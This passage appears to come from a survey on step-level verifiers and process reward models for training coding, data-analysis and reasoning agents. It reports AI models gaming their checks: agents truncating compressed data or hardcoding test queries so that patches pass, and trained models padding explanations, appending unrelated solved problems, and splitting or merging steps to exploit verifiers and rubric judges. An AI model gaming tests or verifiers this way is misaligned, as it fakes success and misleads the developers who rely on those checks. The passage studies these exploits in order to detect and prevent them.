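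| Execution trace | Which lines ran, and with what values | Shows 20 March as the start, but not whether that is the right date |
| Comparison of the system before and after | What the program changed | No change, because the program only calculates |

The fault is in the input, so a verifier has to compare the start date with the order record and the shop's rule. This is a check of evidence support on a number in a program rather than on a sentence. An assertion can make this check, but only if its author knows that the period starts with the purchase. An agent that misunderstood the rule would probably repeat the mistake in its assertion.

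Unit tests are more useful when the code is the product. If an agent wrote a function that decides refunds for the whole shop, a test order that arrived 18 days after its purchase could expose that the function uses the wrong date. If every test order arrived on the day it was purchased, the function would pass all the tests. A trace can show which parts of the function no test has run, and comparing the system's state before and after a run can reveal side effects such as deleted files.

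### Errors that raise no alarm

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, call it a silent error when code runs without an exception but produces a wrong result. In one of their examples, an agent writes code to plot proposed roads with a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around them. The program reports that it has saved the image, but the zone is missing from it.

Silent errors are common in data analysis. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs of a data-analysis agent on three benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to retrieve figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. When the programs ran successfully, between 20.7% and 64.8% of their outputs were silently wrong, depending on the experimental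 condition, often because the program had selected the wrong data or unit.

The Eurostat study also tested what agents gain from error messages, which are available when a program fails but not when it makes a silent error. After a diagnosed repair, 14 of 20 failed runs gave exactly the right answer, compared with 10 of 15 when the agent tried again without a diagnosis. The samples are small, but they provide no sign that the diagnosis helped.

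### Scoring unfinished programs

Unit tests normally run on a finished program, which makes them an outcome reward. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) used them to score each line as a step. They labelled the beginning of a program +1 if any of up to 20 completions passed every test, and −1 otherwise. This follows Math-Shepherd's hard-label rule, with tests in place of a known answer.

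Labelling every line separately would take a lot of work, so the researchers use binary search to find where a program goes wrong. With a five-line program, they first try to complete it from the first three lines. If a completion passes the tests, they try again from the first four. If no completion of those four lines passes, the first three lines get +1 and the last two get −1. A 100-line program takes about seven rounds because each round halves the search range.

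A PRM trained on these labels then scores each line during reinforcement learning. A model could exploit the scores by writing more lines, so Dai and colleagues divide each score by the number of lines. They label comments 0 because comments are easier to write than working code. The PRM's scores count ten times as much when a program fails its tests as when it passes, because they are most useful when the outcome reward gives no guidance.

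The researchers also used the PRM as the starting point for the value function in their training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO uses this function to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. The table shows the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks.

| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 28.2% |
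| Step rewards | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Starting point for the value function | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

Step rewards alone added a percentage point or less. The PRM's training data mattered more. A PRM trained on everything the researchers had collected lowered Doubao-Lite's score to 26.9%, below its score with no PRM. The 29.8% came from a PRM trained only on programs that failed at first but had a beginning that the model could complete correctly.

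Dai and colleagues did not expect the PRM to catch faulty reasoning behind correct results. They argue that catching it matters in mathematics, but that incorrect code is unlikely to pass several unit tests. Their labels depend on that assumption. If the tests for the refund function use only orders with identical purchase and delivery dates, a line that wrongly reads the delivery date will still get +1.

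### Scoring each edit of a software agent

A software agent searches a project, reads and edits files, and runs commands. Most of these steps don't produce a partial program to complete, so later methods score each step by its effect on the project.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, rerun the task's tests after every edit. A bug report usually comes with some tests that fail until somebody fixes the bug, and many more that pass already and should continue to pass. If p is the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed so far, and b the share of passing tests that it has broken, the state of the project has the value

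Φ = p − 0.1 × (1 if any test has broken, otherwise 0) − 0.5b

The reward for an edit is the change in Φ. Suppose the refund software has 4 failing tests and 100 passing ones.

| Edit | p | b | Φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes two tests, breaks five | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.375 | +0.375 |
| Repairs the five | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| Fixes the remaining two | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |

As with progress rewards, the intermediate values cancel out, so an agent gains nothing overall by breaking something and then repairing it. But Φ comes directly from the test results rather than from an estimated chance of success.

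The agent also gets a smaller reward for finding the files that the reference solution changes. It gets partial credit when such a file appears in its search results and full credit when it opens the file, but nothing for opening it again. Unlike most of the agent rewards described so far, this one is for gathering evidence, but it does not check whether the agent's edit follows from what it read.

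Each step's score also includes a discounted share of later changes, so a search gets some credit for the edit it made possible. The method then adds the score to the outcome advantage. The weights are low (0.2 for the tests and 0.05 for the files), so the outcome dominates unless all attempts succeed or all fail.

Running tests after each edit can add little delay because agents spend most of their time reading. In one training run, an average attempt had 47 turns, only about four of which changed the project. A second copy of the project repeated each edit and ran the tests while the agent wrote its next turn. The testing added about two seconds to attempts in which the model spent more than five minutes generating text.

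Cui and colleagues tested the trained agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, and on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per attempt, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE without rewards for tests or files | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
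| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

The last two rows differ only in the step rewards, which raised the success rate by more than four percentage points on both benchmarks and cut the average attempt on SWE-bench Verified by about 34 turns. Most of the benefit on SWE-bench Verified came from the test rewards. Removing them lowered the success rate to 60.7%, while removing the file rewards lowered it to 62.0%.

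*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest competitor on SWE-bench Pro, though its figures in the table come from Cui and colleagues' own reimplementation. It has a language model score each step against a list of criteria, which can cover qualities that no test measures, such as sensible design. It also uses the scores while the agent works, to discard poor actions before the agent takes them. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) uses only this kind of selection, with no further reinforcement learning. Its PRM scores several candidate actions at each step, and the agent takes the best one.

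### Reviewing a run in progress

A reviewer can point out an agent's mistakes and leave the agent to correct them, rather than choose its actions. In *When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a PRM does this for software agents, reviewing the run at fixed intervals. *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar schedule for agents that enter data-science competitions. Its reviewer is itself an agent that reads the record and the files, runs its own checks and reports the relevant criteria that the work fails, with suggested fixes. The reviewer can't change the competing agent's files. When an earlier version also reported the criteria that the work passed, the competing agent acted much the same whether or not the report contained a failure.

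One of their examples shows why the reviewer needs access to the files. An agent had to classify 158,538 voice clips, but its program looked for them in the wrong folder, loaded every clip as silence and so labelled them all "unknown". The program raised no error and produced a valid submission, so the record of the run looked normal. The reviewer opened the predictions, found identical probabilities for every clip and traced them to the wrong folder.

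Across 38 competitions, attempts reached the 61st percentile of the leaderboard on average with reviews and the 51st without them. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the agent was an open model with 80 billion parameters, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks themselves.

Qiu and colleagues trained a much smaller reviewer, DataPRM, with 4 billion parameters. It runs its own code to examine intermediate results, then scores each step 1 (correct), 0.5 (a mistake the agent can correct) or 0 (a mistake it can't recover from). A step would get 0.5 if, for example, the agent guessed a column name and got an error that revealed the file's structure. Existing PRMs tended to score such steps as serious mistakes, even in runs that ended with the right answer.

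When DataPRM chose among 16 attempts at questions from DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, 40.9% of its choices were right, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote and 29.1% for a mathematics PRM with 72 billion parameters. A version that only reasoned about the steps reached 38.9%. Letting it also run code added only about one percentage point, bringing it to 39.8%, and adding the middle score brought it to 40.9%.

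*LLM-as-a-Verifier* instead uses a judge that scores the record on a finer scale without running anything. An ordinary judge outputs its most probable score, but this one outputs the average of all the scores on a 20-point scale, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 15 and 0.4 to 16, an ordinary judge outputs 15 and this one outputs 15.4. The method also repeats the evaluation and averages over three criteria: whether the work meets the specification, has the right output and shows no signs of failure.

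The difference matters when two attempts look equally good. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. The other built a new database and never compared the two versions on the real one. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and declared a tie the other 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. The finer method chose correctly 77 times and incorrectly 23 times.

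On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among three attempts, each by a different model, and reached 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1%, and the best scored 76.8%. Always choosing the best attempt would have given 84.4%.

The paper also proposes using the scores to follow an agent's progress during a run. It measures the correlation between the order of the scores and the order of the steps, where 1 means that the score rises at every step. The correlation was 0.85 for successful runs on Terminal-Bench V2 and 0.77 for failed ones. The paper concludes that the score is a calibrated estimate of progress, but this test can't show that. A score that rose at every step, whatever the agent did, would reach 1 in both cases, and the paper's score usually rose in failed runs too. The paper tests the score as a training reward only in robotics and mathematics, so these experiments don't show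 whether it would help train software agents.

### How exact are the tests?

Methods that use unit tests assume that code that passes is correct. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested this by having a language model write patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that such a patch passed the tests for 28.5% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

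The later version lowers this to 22.4%. Rajan ran the patches alongside the reference solutions and found that three of the 14 tasks had accepted only patches that behaved like the correct fix. The 22.4% still counts any difference in behaviour from the reference, though a patch that differs may be a valid alternative. The figure is 16.3% when counting only patches that a human reader judged to be hacks, and 8.2% when counting only differences on inputs stated in the bug report.

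The rate also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model than the one in the original audit, succeeded on more than half of the tasks when given 30 lines of the reference solution, and on 32.0% without them. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. The tests therefore have no single error rate, but they are clearly not exact.

An attack shows what the tests would accept, which may differ from what agents normally submit. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an auditing agent listed the requirements in the task description, looked for ones the patch might have violated, and wrote a new test. The test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the patch failed it. A second agent then checked that the task really asked for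 the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 1,545 of the attempts (34.4%) were wrong. Counting them as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

Rajan found a much lower error rate among passing patches on DeepSWE, one of the same benchmarks. A strict review confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) by the five highest-scoring models as wrong, whereas Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts they examined. The two audits cover different models and attempts. But 542 patches in Rajan's sample (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. The two reviewing models both called only 47 of these wrong, and the strict review then found 20 of the 47 harmless and 15 unclear. The audits may therefore disagree less about what the programs do than about which differences matter. Running the programs can't settle which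 differences matter, and language models decided this in both audits.

Weak tests also affect training data. In a public set of 5,016 attempts by software agents, Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes that had received a reward. In another set, 9 of 384 rewarded attempts were wrong. Both counts are lower bounds because the audit could miss faults.

Better tests are hard to produce automatically. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the correct solution. Some imported the wrong module, and one expected a function to do the opposite of its documented purpose. A model judge that only read the tests often approved them anyway. When tests weren't required to pass on the correct solution, the judge marked seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

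The software around the tests can fail silently too. One of Rajan's scripts skipped any part of a patch that did not apply and ran the tests on the rest. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes four scoring errors on two public leaderboards. None raised an exception or produced an implausible score, and each came from a decision that seemed sensible on its own. The only way to find them was to recalculate the scores from more detailed records.

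### What step checks could add

Some wrong patches that pass every test are easy to recognise from the code. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a task required compressed snapshots of a program's memory to be smaller than a baseline, and the test compared only their lengths. An agent passed by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which made it impossible to decompress. Its code contained the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". Rajan found a program that was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. A verifier that compared these edits with the task description could reject them.

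This works only if the step score is independent of the tests. The rewards used by Dai and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues would both favour the shortened data, because it turns a failing test into a passing one. These rewards can show which line or edit made the tests pass, but they can't detect problems that the tests don't check for.

Omissions are harder to find by reading. Another patch handled assignments to parts of a list correctly, except when the list was assigned to itself in reverse order. In that case, the program overwrote values it still needed. The code looks reasonable to a reader who hasn't thought of that case, and the tests didn't cover it. A verifier has to think of such inputs and run the code on them, because Rajan's results show that a judge's predictions of what code will do can be unreliable.

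Yao and colleagues combine the two kinds of check. Their method uses the task description to decide what to test, reads the patch to find where it might fail, and runs the code to confirm any failure. It also runs the tests on the original, unpatched project to identify those that pass without any fix and so give no evidence about the patch. The method requires a reference solution to confirm that each new test is fair. Benchmarks have one, but a developer who asks an agent to fix a new bug does not, and would have to decide whether a failed test exposes a fault in the patch or in the test.

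## What models learn when the verifier is wrong

Nearly every verifier makes mistakes, and during training a model can learn to trigger a rare mistake often. Agents trained on Gaia2 learned to write text that misled its verifier, and DeepSeek's report on R1 lists reward hacking among its reasons for giving up on PRMs. A verifier's error rate is a poor measure of this risk, because some errors barely affect training while models learn to exploit others.

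### Which errors affect training

A verifier can be too generous and accept wrong attempts, or too strict and reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a simple formula for the effect of random errors. If the verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of the wrong attempts and rejects a share ρ⁻ of the correct ones, the average rewards of correct and wrong attempts differ by

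J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones gives wrong attempts an average reward of 0.2 and correct ones 0.9. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference between these averages, J = 0.7, matters. Training still moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal than a perfect verifier would give. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, wrong attempts receive higher rewards on average.

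Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one of the surveyed studies, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on MATH problems when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Verifier errors are more dangerous when the model can learn to write something that triggers them. In an arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with correct rewards. When the word triggered the error only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

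When a verifier gives graded scores, its errors matter most if they change the ranking of the attempts in a group. The table shows invented scores for three explanations. One faulty verifier subtracts 0.3 from every score, and the other adds 0.4 to the second explanation's score only.

| | True score | Advantage | All scores 0.3 lower | Advantage | Second score 0.4 higher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
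| First | 0.9 | +1.22 | 0.6 | +1.22 | 0.9 | +0.54 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.86 |
| Third | 0.3 | −1.22 | 0.0 | −1.22 | 0.3 | −1.40 |

The first verifier is wrong about every explanation but has no effect on training. The second is wrong about only one, but training reinforces that explanation more than the best one.

### Scoring a model's reasons exactly

To measure what a faulty verifier teaches, researchers need to know the true quality of every attempt, and they usually don't know it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute that quality. The task is built on access rules like those that decide whether an agent may call a tool. Each situation is described by ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether a message contains passwords, and the possible combinations give 124,416 situations.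 The model reads the situation, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program extracts the features the explanation cites and checks whether they determine the decision.

The check uses minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of feature values that guarantee a decision but would no longer do so if any one were removed. Suppose the shop's software decides refunds from four features: the age of the purchase, membership, payment method and type of product. If a member's purchase is between 31 and 60 days old, the first two features guarantee a refund, whatever the other two are. Neither is enough alone, because the shop would refuse a non-member whose purchase is that old and a member whose purchase is more than 90 days old, so the two together are a minimal sufficient reason.

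The program calculates two quantities and combines them:

- causal precision P = the share of the cited features that belong to a minimal sufficient reason
- causal recall R = the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites
- score = 2PR / (P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision

If a decision has several minimal sufficient reasons, a feature from any of them counts as correct for precision, and recall is measured against the one the explanation covers best.

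| Features cited in the refund example | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and membership | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Membership only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| All four | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

"Causal" here means what determines the decision under the rules, not what influenced the model. The model has the decision before it starts writing, so a high score means that its reasons are correct and relevant, but does not establish causal faithfulness.

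Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12 sets of rules and tested it on 96 situations from four other sets. After training on example explanations, the model scored 0.731. Another 150 steps of reinforcement learning on the exact score raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Rewarding a model for its reasons can therefore improve them, even under unfamiliar rules, if the verifier is exact.

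### What the faulty verifiers taught

The researchers then repeated the training with seven kinds of faulty verifier. They also recorded the exact score of every attempt but did not use it as a reward.

| Verifier used in training | What it gets wrong | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
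| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads whether each feature is cited, at a rate of 5%, 15% or 30% | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678, 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | Uses a Claude Haiku model to extract the features | 0.865 |

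The sufficiency verifier rewarded explanations padded with unnecessary features. The full set of features always guarantees the decision, so an explanation that cites them all gets full marks. By the end of the first run, the verifier gave the test explanations an average of 0.940, although their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation of a blocked email cited eight features, but only three decided the case. The verifier gave it 1.00, but its true score was 0.55. The explanations got slightly shorter during training, so a limit on length would not have prevented the padding.

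The model learned almost nothing from the outcome-only verifier. Since the prompt already contained the decision, nearly every explanation stated it correctly and earned the same reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight attempts in the group had equal rewards, so they gave no training signal. The true score still fell slightly, to 0.714.

Random noise at a rate of 15% left the model worse than it started. Because each situation has ten features, this rate changes the list of cited features in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The damage also depended on the training method. The same noise reduced the true score to about 0.08 in an earlier setup with larger learning steps, smaller groups and no limit on the size of an update.

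The outdated verifier did no clear harm. Its scores were often too low, but it mostly ranked the explanations correctly. The model judge's scores were too high at first, averaging 0.884 when the true score was 0.731. The researchers informally expected the model trained on those scores to exploit the error, but it did about as well as models trained on exact scores. This is encouraging for model judges, although it comes from one judge and one run.

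### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict most of these results without training a model. They wrote test explanations with known faults, such as padding, missing features or a wrong decision, and had each verifier score them. A verifier's selection error is the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and one that chooses at random has 0.5.

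On situations like those used in training, the selection error was 0.209 for the sufficiency verifier, 0.453 for the outcome-only verifier, 0.090 for the model judge and 0.066 for the outdated verifier. Counting wrong decisions would have been misleading, because in another version of the audit an outdated verifier made the wrong decision in 10.1% of all situations but had a selection error of only 0.042.

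The audit also records whether a verifier's scores are too high or too low on average. The researchers found that generous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same selection error, and they recommend erring on the strict side. The 2.3 figure is adjusted for how many training steps gave any signal. Without the adjustment, the sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise verifier had similar selection errors and did similar damage. A second implementation of the experiment provides better evidence. There, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, while 15% noise lowered it by 0.018 and 0.012.

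The sufficiency verifier did less damage in the second implementation, between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs with two different models, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. In seven of the ten runs, the damage was more than twice its standard error. The number of trained parameters and the numerical precision did not explain the difference. An audit can therefore show a developer that a verifier rewards padding, but it can't predict how much damage the padding will do.

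An audit can also test only for problems that someone has thought of, such as padding, and a model in training may discover others. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Since a model's output changes as it learns, a developer would have to repeat the audit on fresh attempts during training.

The researchers recommend countering padding by adding a precision term, so that citing irrelevant features lowers the score. In the refund example, this reduces the score for citing all four features from 1 to 0.67. But a combined score can still hide padding. On public access rules written for real software, the model trained with the sufficiency verifier cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702, yet it had the highest combined score of the six models tested, though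 the differences were not significant. Monitoring precision separately is therefore safer. Measuring precision requires knowing which features are irrelevant, which a program can work out for access rules but usually not for open-ended tasks.

These results come from explanations of access decisions by models with about 4 billion parameters. The researchers also trained models on the real rules, but those tasks were so easy that the rewards rarely differed, and the measured damage was indistinguishable from zero in every case.

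### A verifier trained without answers

Faulty scores are harder to recognise when nobody knows the right answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM for mathematics without using correct answers. A language model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The researchers then picked a written check that agreed with the vote on every step and used it as a training example.

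A 14-billion-parameter PRM trained on these examples scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. When the checking model was given the correct answer, the resulting PRM scored slightly lower, at 66.4. According to the researchers, the answer biased the checking model toward approving flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly, which is the mistake a verifier could make with Run B. The majority vote matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, and a single check matched them on 76%.

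Voting removes occasional mistakes, but not those the checking model makes consistently. Using several different models helps less than one might expect. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that their nine votes counted for only about two independent ones.

The researchers then used their PRMs to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The PRM checked every step, and its verdict on the whole solution served as the reward.

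| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Match with the known answer | 43.9% |
| PRM that only labels the steps | 44.1% |
| PRM that explains each label | 47.4% |

The gain over training on true answers holds when each problem is attempted 16 times, with an average of about 45.2%, compared with 41.4% for true answers. The gain can't come from dividing credit among steps, because the reward was one verdict per solution. It may be that the PRM rejected some correct answers with flawed reasoning, but the experiments do not test this. The PRM that explained its labels was the better reward, although it scored slightly lower on ProcessBench, at 65.7. A verifier's ability to find errors in a fixed set of solutions is therefore an imperfect guide to its value in training.

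### Three ways to exploit a step verifier

The results above required strict rules about the format of a solution. Without them, the model learned to append an unrelated problem it could already solve. In one case, it gave the wrong answer to a question about walking speeds, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received a reward of 1.0. The PRM had apparently scored the appended problem instead of the real one. Within 50 to 100 training steps, rewards were close to perfect, while accuracy on the tests fell to nearly zero.

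The second exploit appeared when Rahman and colleagues made the share of correct steps part of the reward. For a solution with k correct steps out of n and a verdict y of 0 or 1, the reward was

r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Suppose a solution has five steps and one is wrong. Its step score is 0.4 times the fraction of correct steps, or 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19 smaller ones, the score rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, although the reasoning is the same. The trained model did split its steps this way. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and 39 later, partly by writing separate lines for trivial arithmetic.

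In the third exploit, the model learned to do the reverse and put the whole solution into one step. Its reward, taken from earlier work, gives each correct step 1/n, where n is the number of steps, so that writing more steps brings no benefit. Each of ten correct steps earns 0.1, but a single step containing the whole solution earns 1. Dividing scores by length, as Dai and colleagues did, can therefore create a new incentive.

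Format rules stopped the first exploit by allowing only one marked answer per solution, with nothing after it. A program can enforce such a rule exactly, so enforcement doesn't depend on the verifier's judgment. For the other two exploits, the researchers propose penalties on the number of steps. These are less reliable because no number is right for every problem, and a penalty strong enough to prevent splitting may encourage merging. A format rule also deals only with the exploit it was written for, so it would not affect the padding that the sufficiency verifier rewarded or the invented membership in Run B.

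Step labels were still useful when the researchers applied them differently. In their best method, only correct steps in good solutions and incorrect steps in bad ones keep their advantage. Gui and colleagues' FaithRL does the same when α = 0, but its labels mark evidence support instead of correctness. Average accuracy on three of the benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, the model exploited this method too, by writing solutions so long that the PRM missed most of their errors.

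### Weak and strong judges

A developer can look for exploits by scoring the same attempts with a second verifier that plays no part in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this for open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model considered met. In each subject, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The second verifier was a separate panel of three leading models from different companies.

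At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | From 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
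| New credits that the panel rejected, science | From 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

As training with the weak judge went on, more of what the model learned was how to satisfy the judge. This hurt its performance on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark. Its score peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge continued to improve. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

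The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. For example, if a criterion required the agent to confirm the customer's membership in the records, a judge might accept the statement "as a member, you have 60 days". The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made all three kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions.

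The separate panel works as a check because its judgments are never used to reward the model. If a developer added them to the reward, the model could learn to exploit the panel's weaknesses too. The panel is also expensive and may share some errors with the training judge. In a comparison with medical and scientific experts, it agreed with them about as much as experts usually agree with each other, so it is a reasonable but inexact reference.

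Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for when to stop training that takes less compute. The model answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they calculate how much less probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they didn't indicate when to stop.

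### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Even a perfect judge can reward bad answers if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model to the medical model trained using the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of the questions, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answer for 78.4%. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

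About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. This resembles scoring recall without precision. A model can gain marks by adding facts, warnings and headings, and loses little if some of them are wrong or irrelevant. The researchers did not retrain the model with a balanced rubric, so they did not show that the imbalance caused the decline. However, the longer answers contained more incorrect claims, which is consistent with this explanation. A rubric for the refund agent should therefore deduct marks for unsupported claims as well as award them for mentioning the rules and the membership.

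### What the training record cannot reveal

It would be convenient to detect exploits from the training data alone, without audits or a second verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this is impossible in general. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then

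correct = p(1 − q)

Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Training raises p, but nothing in the reward controls q. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward improves, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct, p(1 − q), falls from 0.35 to 0.32. This share falls whenever p q̇ > (1 − q) ṗ, where ṗ and q̇ are the rates of change of p and q. The left side is the loss from more accepted answers being wrong, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance.

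The impossibility proof compares two cases with the same model, verifier and random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in the first case, but some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training is identical and produces the same record. A method that uses only this record therefore cannot tell the cases apart, and cannot guarantee that it will make wrong answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer.

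The proof doesn't rule out methods that use some knowledge of the task, because it assumes the method has none. For example, a reader who knows that membership must come from the shop's list can find the fault in Run B. The proof is also compatible with the stopping signal that Mahmoud and colleagues found, which worked in their experiments but isn't guaranteed to work with every verifier.

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Their method calculates a change to the model that would make the audited wrong answers less likely, then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. The model then replaces wrong answers with correct ones instead of ones the verifier rejects. The theoretical guarantee requires audits that cover all the wrong answers the verifier accepts, although partial audits can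 work if they push the model in a similar direction to full audits.

In a test, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a wrong answer with the right ending. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing all accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. However, the setup made cheating unusually easy, and the audits were always right. Auditing a quarter of accepted attempts would be a lot of work for refund conversations, so the auditor would probably be another model that also makes errors.

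### Which errors to fix first

The verifier errors that are most frequent on a single task may not be the most important ones to fix. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the error rate constant.

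Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer for only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with large differences between runs. With a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When every problem had its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

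Corrections that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, depending on which errors they removed. The researchers recommend first fixing errors that make the verifier accept the same wrong answer across many tasks, particularly if the model already tends to give that answer.

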